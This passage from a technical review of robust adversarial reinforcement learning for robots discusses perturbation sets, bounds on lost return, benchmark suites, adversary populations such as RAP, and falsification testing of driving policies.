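so the adversary can only produce forces that the policy itself would choose at some nearby state. If the policy gives the same command throughout the neighbourhood, the adversary has no effect. A false observation can imitate a heavier cart only where the policy happens to choose a suitably weaker force nearby. Zhang and colleagues themselves consider robust MDPs more suitable for changes in mass or length.

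Observation errors represent delay much better. When a command arrives one step late, the cart acts on the state of one step ago, exactly as if its sensors were one step behind. The neighbourhood only has to include how far the cart moves and how much its speed changes in one step, which may be tiny even if the command changes by $2U$. However, the adversary would have to remember the previous state, and the theory of Zhang and colleagues assumes an adversary that uses only the current state. The same error may therefore need a very large budget in one channel and a small one in another.

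This formulation also has weaker theoretical properties. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the best ordinary policy gets no reward once the adversary shows it false states, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and gets some. They prove that in some cases no policy that relies only on the current observation is best at every state, so a designer may have to accept worse performance in one state to improve it in another. They also show that an attack can reduce the return by at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities within the neighbourhood, and they use this bound to justify penalising such changes during training. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the constant is about 19,800. The return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only for changes below about half a per cent.

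### Disturbing physical parameters

Action and observation errors both change only the command sent to the motors, so they can represent only matched errors. Changes to the simulator's physical parameters do not have this limitation, and a designer can vary the length of a pole as easily as the mass of a cart. But a range of cart masses represents only errors in the mass, not gusts or delays, and the simulator needs a parameter for every error the designer wants to include.

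The following table compares the channels for the cart. The rows for force and mass use the limits from the example.

| What the adversary changes | Heavier cart | Lighter cart | One-step delay | Sideways push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force along the motor's axis | up to 1.33 times nominal | down to 0.8 times nominal | if the command changes by at most $0.25U$ per step | never |
| Action, noisy version with $\alpha=0.125$ | up to 1.33 times nominal | not at full power | not for a full reversal | never |
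| Action, probabilistic version with $\alpha<1$ | not as a lasting change | not as a lasting change | not as a lasting change | never |
| Observation | depends on the policy | not at full power | if one step's movement is within the neighbourhood | never |
| Mass, from 0.8 to 1.33 times nominal | up to 1.33 times nominal | down to 0.8 times nominal | no | never |

The designer can fill the last column by giving the adversary a sideways force.

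In practice, forces may be a better substitute for parameters than these strict comparisons suggest. *Crossing The Gap* (2020) compared ways of transferring policies from a simulator to real robots without further training, using three tasks. Randomising the simulator's parameters did no better than injecting random forces, which takes much less effort to set up. The comparison allowed little tuning for each task and used random forces instead of a learned adversary, so it only partly supports the premise of Pinto and colleagues.

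### How much return can an omitted error cost?

The guarantee does not hold for an error outside the set, but if the error is small, the damage is still bounded. The L1 distance measures the size of the error by adding up the absolute differences between two probability distributions over next states. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no outcome in common.

Suppose that some member $Q$ of the uncertainty set differs from the true transition function $P$ by at most $e$ in L1 distance, at every state and action. Let rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and let $z^*$ again be the guaranteed return over the set. Then

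$$R(\pi^*,P)\ \ge\ z^*-\frac{\gamma\,e\,r_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The policy's return under $Q$ is at least $z^*$ because $Q$ is in the set. By the simulation lemma, the same policy's return under $P$ can be lower than its return under $Q$ by at most the fraction on the right. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh in 2002.

The lemma is simple to derive. An L1 distance of $e$ means that at most $e/2$ of the probability has moved between next states. At worst, it has moved from a state with the highest possible future return, $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, to one with a return of zero. One such error lowers the expected return by at most $\gamma e r_{\max}/(2(1-\gamma))$, and summing the discounted losses over all later steps divides this bound by another $1-\gamma$. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024)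 gives the same formula for rewards between 0 and 1.

With $\gamma=0.99$, $e=0.01$ and $r_{\max}=1$, the possible loss is 49.5 out of a maximum return of 100, so moving half a per cent of the probability at each step could reduce the return by about half. Most of this loss is due to the long horizon. At $\gamma=0.9$, the same error reduces the return by at most 0.45 out of 10.

Lobel and Parr show that the classical formula is too pessimistic, because it lets the errors of successive steps move more probability than there is. For identical rewards between 0 and 1, their replacement is

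$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e/2)}$$

which gives about 33.1 in place of 49.5. They also prove that nobody can improve on it without further assumptions. Their example has one state that pays 1 at every step and another that pays nothing. In the model, the agent stays in the good state forever. In the true system, it drops into the bad state with probability $e/2$ at each step and never returns.

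For example, a robot might have a 1 in 200 chance at each step of falling and being unable to get up. If it instead lost one step's reward and then recovered, the L1 distance would be the same, but the loss would be about 0.5. The bound has to allow for the permanent fall because the distance does not depend on what happens afterwards, so the actual loss can be smaller than the bound.

The same limit applies to safety constraints. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) requires a second discounted sum, such as a measure of safety, to stay above a threshold for every transition function in the set. If that threshold is 60 in the numerical example, an error just outside the set could reduce the sum to about 27.

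The condition on $e$ is also strict, since it has to hold even at states the robot almost never visits. The *Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a variant that instead uses the average error over the model's training data, but adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data.

L1 distance is an awkward measure for robots. In a simulator without randomness, a cart that ends up a millimetre from its predicted position has reached a different state with certainty, so the distance is 2 and the improved bound is consistent with a loss of 99 out of 100. Randomness in the motion helps only a little. If the next position is normally distributed, an L1 distance of 0.01 corresponds to a shift in its mean of only about one eightieth of its standard deviation. Most errors in mass or friction would shift the mean further, so the formula seldom rules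 out a near-total loss.

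## How do trained policies fare against disturbances left out of the set?

The bound on lost return allows almost any outcome outside the perturbation set, so researchers have to test policies there to learn how they behave. In most of the tests below, robust training still helped against disturbances it had not included. Few of the tests show how much better the policies would have done if training had included those disturbances.

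### From one channel to another

Researchers can test transfer cleanly by training a policy on one kind of disturbance and measuring it on another. Pinto and colleagues did this with changes in mass and friction, and policies trained only against pushes lost less return than the baseline. To find out whether this holds generally, researchers need to repeat the test on many tasks with agreed perturbation sets, and two public test suites now make that easier.

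*RRLS* (Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite; Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides six simulated robots, each with two kinds of perturbation set: forces modeled on those in RARL, and ranges for one, two or three physical parameters, such as masses and friction. A researcher can therefore train a Hopper against pushes on its foot and then test it on many combinations of friction and torso mass.

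The ranges come from an earlier method for training against the worst physical parameters. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) follows the same protocol and lists these values, among others:

| Robot | Parameter | Standard value | Range in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | friction | 0.4 | 0.1 to 4.0 |
| HalfCheetah | torso mass | 6.36 | 0.1 to 7.0 |
| Hopper | friction | 1.00 | 0.1 to 3.0 |
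| Hopper | torso mass | 3.53 | 0.1 to 3.0 |
| Ant | torso mass | 0.33 | 0.1 to 3.0 |
| Ant | front left leg mass | 0.04 | 0.01 to 3.0 |

Some of these disturbance sets have odd limits. HalfCheetah's torso can be about 64 times lighter than the standard one but only 10 per cent heavier, so the set excludes the heaviest torso that Pinto and colleagues tested, with a mass of about 8. The Hopper set excludes the standard Hopper, whose torso is heavier than the maximum. Even a policy that solved the minimax problem perfectly on this set would therefore have no guarantee on the unmodified robot.

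*Robust Gymnasium* covers more channels, letting users disturb the observed state, the observed reward, the action or the environment in about sixty tasks. It separates evaluations in which the disturbance is present during both training and testing from those in which it appears only after training. Only the second kind measures the effect of leaving a disturbance out of training. The paper tests an ordinary PPO policy for HalfCheetah both ways, with random noise on its observations or its actions. The policy's return fell quickly as the noise grew, and it fell further when the noise had been absent from training.

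The suite's experiments on robust methods kept the disturbance on during training, so they provide little evidence about transfer to new disturbances. One method, OMPO, was trained and tested on an Ant whose gravity swung between normal and twice normal while the wind also varied. It did much worse than under steady conditions, but an incomplete set of disturbances cannot be the reason, because it had trained with the changing gravity. Another method, ATLA, which trains against an adversary that falsifies observations, did worse than a rival on a task where a robot arm had to open doors whose position and handle height varied together. ATLA had also trained with the changing doors, so this result doesn't test transfer either, though it might mean that training on false observations is poor preparation for a changed workspace.

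Combinations of disturbances also need testing, because a set that covers a heavy cart and a headwind separately may not cover both at once. *Robust Gymnasium* lets a user combine channels, such as sensor noise and human interference, and notes that only a few earlier papers involved more than one. Both suites are still new, and the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes them as less mature than the general robustness libraries in machine learning and not yet widely adopted.

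### From the feet to the torso

A disturbance can also be new because of where it acts. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025) trained TopA, a two-legged robot that is 70 centimetres tall and weighs 20 kilograms. Their adversary could push the robot's feet, alter its commanded velocity, and falsify its reading of the direction of gravity. They based this training on Shi and colleagues' (2024) method for attacking the controllers of four-legged robots.

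One simulation test of the finished policies applied pushes to the robot's torso, where the adversary had never pushed. The pushes were constant forces of up to 30 newtons, about 15 per cent of the robot's weight, in different directions. In ten-second trials, the robot stayed up for an average of 9.71 seconds with the policy trained with the adversary, and 8.48 seconds with the same policy trained without one.

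A third policy, trained without an adversary, lasted only 4.77 seconds. Its simulator treated TopA's knee and ankle as independent joints, although a linkage couples them on the real robot. Correcting this error in the nominal model gained three times as many seconds as adding the adversary did. But the ten-second limit may understate the adversary's usefulness, because only 1.52 seconds were left to gain after the correction, and the adversary gained 1.23 of them.

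The comparison suggests that training against disturbances at the feet helped with pushes on the torso, but two details weaken this evidence. All three policies had also trained with random pushes that changed the robot's velocity by up to 2.5 metres per second, so being knocked off course was not new to any of them. The adversarial phases also added as many as 1,000 training iterations to the original 1,000. If the other policies stopped after the first 1,000, some of the improvement could come from longer training.

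Training with an adversary helped greatly when the test disturbed a channel that the adversary had also disturbed. The researchers added random errors to the velocity command and ran each policy 100 times. With the largest errors, the policy trained with the adversary succeeded in 73 per cent of the runs, compared with 12 per cent for the policy trained without it.

They also tested the policies on the real robot, using an indoor course of about 100 metres with tiles, wooden floors, door frames and narrow corridors. The policy from the simplified simulator could not finish. Of the other two, the one trained without the adversary finished in about 6 minutes and the one trained with it in 3.1 minutes. The adversarially trained policy later ran for 40 minutes at public demonstrations with no intervention. This is good evidence that the training works on hardware, but weaker evidence about omitted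 disturbances, because nobody measured what disturbed the robot on the course. Training had varied the floor's friction by 25 per cent in either direction, and the tiles and wood may have been within that range.

### Stronger pushes and heavier loads

In *ADAPT*, Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained policies for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, with forces of up to 40 newtons on the torso, then tested them in simulation with forces of up to 60 newtons. They used no adversary in training, only external forces that grew as training proceeded. They compared two policies with the same network design and training, one of which also received a running estimate of the disturbance.

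The estimate comes from the robot's equations of motion:

$$M(q)\,\dot v+C(q,v)\,v+g(q)=\tau_m+\tau_e$$

Here $q$ and $v$ are the positions and velocities of the body and joints, $M$ is the inertia, $C$ and $g$ account for the effects of motion and gravity, and $\tau_m$ is the effect of the motors. Whatever these terms leave unexplained goes into $\tau_e$, including pushes, loads and errors in the model itself. Computing $\tau_e$ directly would require the acceleration $\dot v$, which is very noisy on a real robot. The program therefore follows the momentum $M(q)v$ and corrects its estimate $\hat\tau_e$ by

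$$\frac{d\hat\tau_e}{dt}=K(\tau_e-\hat\tau_e)$$

This update can be computed from momentum, without measuring acceleration. On the real robot $K$ was 3 per second, so the estimate closes about 63 per cent of the gap to a new constant force in a third of a second, and a noise filter delays it further. The estimate is fast enough for a steady pull or a load, but too slow for a sudden blow.

In the simulated tests, the policy with the estimate kept closer to the commanded speed and drifted less at both 40 and 60 newtons. Both policies had trained on the same forces, so the improvement at 60 newtons came from better information, not from a larger set of disturbances. A physics-based estimate can still be reasonable for a force that never occurred in training, although the network has to extrapolate when responding to it.

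Lyu and colleagues attached weights of 1, 2 and 4 kilograms to the real robot's right hand and had it walk forwards. The policy without the estimate leaned towards the weight and drifted further sideways as the weight increased. The policy with the estimate leaned away from the weight and walked straighter, even with 4 kilograms, which was beyond the training range. They ran three trials per condition and published the results as graphs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

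It is also unclear how new the hand loads were. The paper's introduction describes them as never encountered in training, but its appendix mentions forces applied during training to the torso and the "end-effectors", which normally means the hands. The 4-kilogram weight was therefore a larger disturbance than those used in training, but perhaps not one in a new place.

Yu, Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning under model misspecification*, also let the policy infer what is disturbing it, but from its memory of earlier observations and actions. A robot that has slipped once, for example, could infer that the floor is icy. They assume that parameters such as mass and friction rarely change, and report that this approach performs better than traditional robust training.

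### Searching for failures after training

In the tests with pushes and weights, researchers chose a modest number of conditions by hand. A search can find far worse ones within the same limits. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, whose walking policies had trained without an adversary. They disturbed each robot's observations within a fixed limit, which was larger for ANYmal, and recorded how much reward the robot lost.

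| How the disturbance was chosen | Aliengo | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| One step along the gradient | 13.0% | 20.6% |
| STAR, a learned search | 33.9% | 45.4% |

A tester who tried only random noise would have concluded that both policies were nearly immune.

The gradient method uses the policy's weights to calculate which small change in the sensor readings would distort its output most. This ignores what happens later, and the robot can often recover from one bad action. STAR adds a second network, trained by reinforcement learning to choose which readings to disturb in each state. This network's reward is the negative of the robot's. STAR also favours disturbances that take the robot into many different states, including ones from which it cannot easily recover. It still needs access to the policy's weights, a channel to disturb and a budget. Because STAR disturbs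 only observations, a robot whose policy withstands it might still fall when someone pushes its torso.

*Robust Gymnasium* includes a simpler search in which a language model picks the false observations. The program sends the model the current state and the latest rewards, and asks for a slightly altered state within set limits. These false observations lowered the return of a PPO policy for Ant more than uniform noise within the same limits did. Again, the researchers had chosen the limits and which channel to disturb.

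Falsification is a search for violations of a stated rule. Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020) used it on two driving systems, a braking assistant and an adaptive cruise control, in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote the rule in metric temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold and when. The rule is that the car must never collide with the car ahead or drive backwards.

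Knowing only whether a drive obeyed the rule gives a search little guidance, so the falsifier computes a number that is positive if the drive obeyed the rule and negative if it broke it. The size of the number shows by how much.

1. It samples starting positions, starting speeds and sequences of acceleration for the car ahead.
2. It simulates the policy's response to each sample and computes the margin.
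3. It keeps the few samples with the lowest margins and shifts its sampling distribution towards them.
4. It repeats these steps until the distribution settles, and then draws scenarios from it.

Wang and colleagues also used these scenarios for further training, so their falsifier served as an adversary. They compared it with RARL's learned adversary, which controlled the acceleration of the car ahead, and with training on recorded motorway traffic alone. The test consisted of 28,037 recorded scenarios that the policies had not seen, and as many with random accelerations. These are the shares of scenarios that ended in a collision, averaged over ten policies for each method:

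| Training | Braking, recorded traffic | Braking, random | Cruise control, recorded traffic | Cruise control, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 4.59% | 6.05% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Learned adversary | 2.70% | 3.59% | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| Falsifier | 0.015% | 0.025% | 0 | 0 |

On recorded traffic, the braking assistant had about 757 collisions when trained with the learned adversary and about 4 when trained with the falsifier. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the learned adversary's search for situations with low reward, which need not be dangerous. This is plausible for the cruise control, whose reward also depends on speed and distance. It does not fit the braking assistant, which gets −1 for a collision or for reversing and 0 otherwise, so low reward and danger are the same thing. A likelier reason is that the learned adversary gets no signal until it causes a crash,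 while the falsifier distinguishes near misses from wide ones. The falsifier could also choose the starting distance, which the other methods drew at random.

All the scenarios take place in a single straight lane with one car ahead, and the researchers removed every lane-changing car from the recordings. None of the three training sets or two test sets therefore includes a car that cuts in from the next lane, and no search over accelerations will produce one.

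Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. The engineer supplies a probability model of the disturbances, for example a normal distribution for sensor noise. A reinforcement learner then chooses the disturbances and earns reward for causing a failure, with a penalty for improbable choices. The result depends on how accurate the probability model is, and the search cannot include a disturbance that the model leaves out.

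### Why did the policy fail?

A robot may fall in one of these tests because the disturbance was missing from the perturbation set, because the policy was so poorly optimised that the robot would have fallen even under disturbances it had practised with, or because the disturbance was too strong for any policy. Widening the set helps only in the first case, and in the third it lowers the guaranteed return.

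Testing a policy under its own training conditions is a simple check for poor optimisation. In TopA's simulated tests, the policy with the correct leg model and no adversary fell while walking forwards at 0.5 metres per second without being pushed. The test simulator differed from the training simulator, which may have contributed, but the lack of torso pushes in training clearly did not cause the fall. Aliengo's policy had about 0.46 falls per 100 control steps without disturbance and 1.42 under STAR, so about a third of its falls under attack reflect its existing failure rate.

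If a policy does well against the disturbances in its training set but badly against others, researchers can train a second policy with the missing disturbance included. If the second policy copes, that would show that the disturbance was survivable and that leaving it out mattered. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the second policy might be poorly optimised too.

To show that a test is passable without relying on training, one needs an argument from physics. Wang and colleagues had one for their driving tests. They started the car ahead at least this far away:

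$$s_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v_f^2-v_l^2}{2a_{\max}}+v_f\,\delta$$

where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the following and leading cars, $a_{\max}$ is the strongest braking of either car (10 metres per second squared) and $\delta$ is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. At 30 metres per second behind a car doing 20, the distance is 34 metres. A follower that starts this far back can always stop in time, even if the leader brakes as hard as it can.

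Every collision in the test was therefore avoidable. The policy trained only on recorded traffic crashed in 4.59 per cent of the recorded test scenarios, which came from the same roads and data set as its training scenarios. These tests involved no new kind of disturbance, so the likely cause is poor optimisation or too little practice with rare emergencies. The cause is likely similar for the policies trained against the learned adversary, which already controlled the leading car's acceleration but apparently did not find the dangerous sequences.

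One successful policy is also enough to show that a disturbance is survivable. At 60 newtons, the humanoid with the force estimate drifted less than the one without it, so the motors could produce better walking than the policy without the estimate achieved. It is unknown whether another policy without the estimate could have done as well.

There may be no evidence that any policy can cope with the extreme ends of the benchmark ranges. Ant's front left leg, for example, can have 75 times its standard mass, and a low score might mean only that no policy can walk with a leg that heavy. The transfer experiments showed that training on one disturbance helps with another, but we cannot tell from them how much more a complete set would have gained. Pinto and colleagues did not compare their policies with ones trained directly on changed masses, and Maslennikov and colleagues did not train a TopA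 whose adversary pushed the torso.

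## Does the learned adversary use the whole set it is given?

A policy can fail against a disturbance in its perturbation set because it trains only against the disturbances the adversary applies. A learned adversary may converge on a few of those the set allows.

### Wind from the north or the south

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. A deterministic adversary always blows the same way in a given state, so the robot learns to lean into that wind. If the wind later stops or reverses, the lean may topple the robot.

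Suppose the robot can choose between three gaits, with these returns:

| Gait | North wind | South wind |
|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 |
| Walk carefully | 7 | 7 |

Walking carefully has the best worst case, so it solves the minimax problem, but alternating training may never find it. While the adversary is frozen on north wind, leaning north works best. The adversary then switches to south wind, the robot learns to lean south, and the cycle repeats. Walking carefully works best only when the chance of north wind is between 30 and 70 per cent. Vinitsky and colleagues cite a 1964 result by Lloyd Shapley, who showed that players who keep responding to each other in this way can cycle without reaching an equilibrium.

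Most neural-network adversaries for robots act with some randomness, drawing a force at each step from a normal (Gaussian) distribution whose mean depends on the state. If the spread is small, the wind is nearly constant and the robot can lean into it. If the spread is large and the mean is zero, the gusts mostly cancel out, and the average force over 100 steps is typically a tenth as large as a single gust. In both cases, the robot does not have to prepare for a strong, steady wind that could come from either side.

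To teach that, the adversary would have to pick a direction at random before each walk and then stick to it. Game theorists call a random choice between whole policies a mixed strategy, and a single fixed policy a pure one. With mixed strategies $p$ for the protagonist and $q$ for the adversary, the objective becomes

$$\max_{p}\ \min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p,\ \nu\sim q}\left[R(\pi,\nu)\right]$$

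The adversary gains nothing by mixing disturbance policies against a protagonist that has stopped learning, since the worst single policy does at least as much damage as any mixture. Mixing matters during training because it stops the protagonist from specialising.

The protagonist may need to randomise too, as in the noisy action-robust MDP. In an example from Tessler and colleagues, the reward is the square of the performed action, which lies between −1 and 1. If the adversary's share of the action is 0.25 and the protagonist always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, so the performed action is 0.5 and the reward is 0.25. If the protagonist instead plays −1 or 1 with equal probability, the adversary's best response is 0, and the expected reward is about 0.56.

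### Training against a population

The algorithm that Vinitsky and colleagues propose, Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), approximates a mixed strategy with several adversaries.

1. The program creates one protagonist and several adversaries, all with random starting weights.
2. Before each practice run, it picks one adversary at random, with equal probabilities. That adversary disturbs the robot for the whole run.
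3. After a batch of runs, it updates the protagonist using all of them, and each adversary using only the runs in which it took part.
4. It repeats the last two steps until training ends.

If the protagonist learns to cancel one adversary's pushes, another adversary can gain by pushing differently. The adversaries get no reward for differing from each other. Any variety comes from their random starting weights and the randomness of the updates. The researchers expected the adversaries to end up identical on tasks with only one way to fail.

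Each adversary adds a motor command to the protagonist's. The protagonist's commands range from −1 to 1 and the adversary's from −0.25 to 0.25, the same ratio as in the cart example. The researchers limited the two commands separately so that the protagonist could not cancel disturbances by keeping its commands at the limit.

They then tested each policy against adversaries from training runs with different random seeds. All the adversaries could apply the same disturbances, so a policy that had solved the minimax problem would have kept its guaranteed return against any of them. The policies trained with one adversary had high returns against their own adversary but very low returns against those from other runs. Their returns at the end of training were therefore misleading, because their own adversary was not using disturbances in the set that could defeat them. The policies trained with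 three adversaries generally did well against the adversaries from other runs too.

This could also have happened if the three adversaries were weaker, since each trained on only a third of the runs. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue against it, citing the policies' better performance under changed physics. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial training often overfits in multi-agent learning too, and proposes a stochastic adversary.

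### Results under changed friction

The researchers chose training settings, such as the learning rate, by each method's average return on a grid of torso masses and friction coefficients. They then ran eight hold-out tests per robot, which gave some body parts (or the floor) the highest friction from the grid and the others the lowest. The comparison with domain randomization was demanding, because that method trained directly on the grid's ranges. These are the average hold-out returns over ten training runs:

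| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

On Hopper, training against three adversaries gave a return 75 per cent higher than training against one, and almost matched domain randomization. On HalfCheetah, five adversaries gave a return 13 per cent higher than one, while on Ant a population hardly helped. The researchers tried up to eleven adversaries on Hopper and found that the hold-out return rose as the number increased to three, then generally declined. The total amount of training was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population trained on fewer runs. The researchers suspect that this caused the decline but did not establish it.

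On HalfCheetah, domain randomization did much worse than training without disturbances, even on the grid, where it averaged 3864 and ordinary training averaged 5659. The friction had ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 times its standard value. Vinitsky and colleagues found that the domain-randomized policy did much better at low friction than elsewhere, and suggested that it had given up return at other values because domain randomization optimises an average. But a policy that maximised the average over these conditions would score at least as well on average as one trained without them. The training must therefore have stopped at a poor solution, and the researchers do partly blame optimisation.

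With a friction range of 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. Unlike the first range, this one includes the robot's standard friction. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that domain randomization needs carefully chosen ranges and that RAP does not. RAP doesn't need a friction range, but someone still has to choose the disturbance channel and the limit, as with RARL.

### Better forces or more adversaries?

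On Hopper's mass and friction grid, training with a single adversary did slightly worse than training with none, with a return of 1094 against 1182. Pinto and colleagues had reported clear improvements with one adversary in their method, RARL. Vinitsky and colleagues conjecture that the results differ because RARL applied hand-designed forces to carefully selected parts of the robot. If so, choosing the right disturbances can partly make up for having only one adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues did not test this conjecture, and the two studies also used different learning algorithms, TRPO and PPO.

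*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) provides some relevant evidence, because it combines RARL's forces with both algorithms. Its method keeps a herd of ten adversaries. In each round, it estimates the protagonist's return against each one, improves the three most damaging, and then trains the protagonist against the worst three. RAP trains against all its adversaries equally, which Dong and colleagues thought gave too little weight to the worst case.

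Like Pinto and colleagues, they tested each finished policy by training new adversaries against it, in this case from ten random starts. This is a more direct test than swapping existing adversaries, since each new adversary learns to exploit that particular policy. These are the normalised returns under the new adversaries:

| Algorithm | Robot | One adversary | RAP with ten | Herd of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
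| TRPO | Hopper | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| TRPO | HalfCheetah | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| TRPO | Walker2d | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| PPO | Hopper | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| PPO | HalfCheetah | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| PPO | Walker2d | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The herd has the highest average in five of the six rows, although some results vary widely. For HalfCheetah with TRPO, RAP's return is 0.24 with a reported spread of 0.36. On Hopper with PPO, a single adversary was as good as the herd and better than RAP, but with TRPO and the same forces it was clearly worse than both. RARL's choice of forces therefore cannot fully explain how well a single adversary works.

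Dong and colleagues also prove that replacing a single adversary with a herd doesn't change the solution of the minimax problem. Both come from the same permitted set, so the most damaging member of the best possible herd does exactly as much damage as the best possible single adversary. Any benefit from using a herd must therefore come from searching that set better.

One of their theorems addresses how many adversaries a good search needs when the protagonist is fixed and the adversaries are drawn at random. If a random adversary has a 1 per cent chance of coming close enough to the worst case, it takes 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of including one that does. Ten would be enough only if the chance were at least about 26 per cent. The herd's adversaries can improve during training, so ten may be more effective than this calculation suggests.

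The researchers also intended the average over the worst three to make the policy less cautious when the set includes unlikely disturbances. This works only while the three differ. If the search were perfect, all three could be the same worst disturbance policy, and their average would equal the minimum.

### Other ways to search the set

Even one adversary and one protagonist can get stuck. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, show this with a game in which the protagonist picks $\theta$ to maximise

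$$f(\theta,\omega)=\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega$$

and the adversary picks $\omega$ to minimise it. If the product $\theta\omega$ starts above 0.5, ordinary gradient training ends where it equals 0.5, for example at $\theta=1$ and $\omega=0.5$. The protagonist's score there is −0.25, the lowest it can get against that $\omega$, and it could get 0 by moving to $\theta=0$ or $\theta=2$. But the slope is zero at that point, so the training stops.

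Their remedy is to add random noise to every update of both networks, so that training samples many policies instead of settling on one. When the adversary altered the robots' actions, this made the policies more robust to changed masses in simulation. They claim that the noise makes training more stable, but not that it defines the solution better. Training with the noise but no adversary gave policies comparable to or better than those from ordinary adversarial training, so some of the noise's benefit may not come from covering more of the perturbation set.

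Another approach is to build the population of adversaries deliberately. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes methods from game theory, such as policy-space response oracles, that repeatedly add a best response to the population and then calculate how often to use each member. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness*, replace the single worst adversary with a worst-case distribution of adversaries and train the protagonist to raise a lower quantile of its returns. They observe that missing the worst case and including implausible cases do not cancel each other out. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, similarly say that substitute adversaries leave blind spots. They reformulate the worst-case problem so that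 an adversarial network has to approximate only one parameter.

A more accurate worst case is not always better for training, though. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes the lower returns of adversarially trained policies to the strongest adversaries, which make the optimisation problem harder.

### What extra adversaries cannot add

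RAP's adversaries can only change motor commands, so adding more adversaries does not let them imitate unmatched errors. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may involve dynamics these adversaries cannot represent, and that this may have limited the results.

Hopper's average in the hold-out tests hides a sharp division between five tests and the other three, which the paper's appendix makes visible:

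| Training | Average of five tests | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 420 | 557 |
| One adversary | 1166 | 497 |
| Three adversaries | 2192 | 603 |
| Five adversaries | 2148 | 590 |
| Domain randomization | 1608 | 1683 |

Three adversaries beat domain randomization by a wide margin on five of the eight tests. On the other three, no number of adversaries made much difference. The policies from domain randomization did as well on those three tests as on the other five, so the tests were not impossible. Two of the three gave Hopper's foot high friction. The third is labeled as not doing so, but the appendix lists the last two tests in reverse order. If their labels are swapped, the three tests are exactly those with a high-friction foot.

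The adversaries act through the motors and cannot change the friction between the foot and the ground, which would explain this pattern. The explanation is incomplete, though, because the populations coped well with low friction at the foot. Settling the question would require repeating the tests with adversaries that can change the friction.

Vinitsky and colleagues hoped to try adversaries that control the dynamics directly. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) does something close to this with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the next state. The adversary alters this internal prediction, so its disturbances can go beyond motor errors.

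Training new adversaries can help a designer tell whether the earlier adversary missed part of its disturbance set or the set lacks a type of disturbance. If new adversaries limited to the same set defeat the policy, the earlier search missed part of it, and training against a population of adversaries may help. If the policy withstands them but fails on a floor where another policy works, the designer should add a disturbance that represents that floor.

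## How strong should the adversary be allowed to be?

Training against more adversaries searches a perturbation set more thoroughly, but someone still has to choose the budget, which limits how hard any adversary can push. A budget that is too small leaves out disturbances that the robot will meet, while one that is too large can make the policy overcautious, the task impossible or the training unstable.

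The cart with one motor illustrates the cost of a large budget. Suppose it has to stop before a wall, its motor can brake with a force of at most $U$, and the adversary may push it towards the wall. With a budget of $0.25U$, the cart needs a third more braking distance than it would without an adversary, and with a budget of $0.9U$ it needs ten times the distance. A policy trained against the larger budget therefore brakes far too early on a calm day. If the budget exceeds $U$, no policy can guarantee a stop, and the worst case no longer tells a good policy from a bad one. (Some methods therefore score policies by regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return.)

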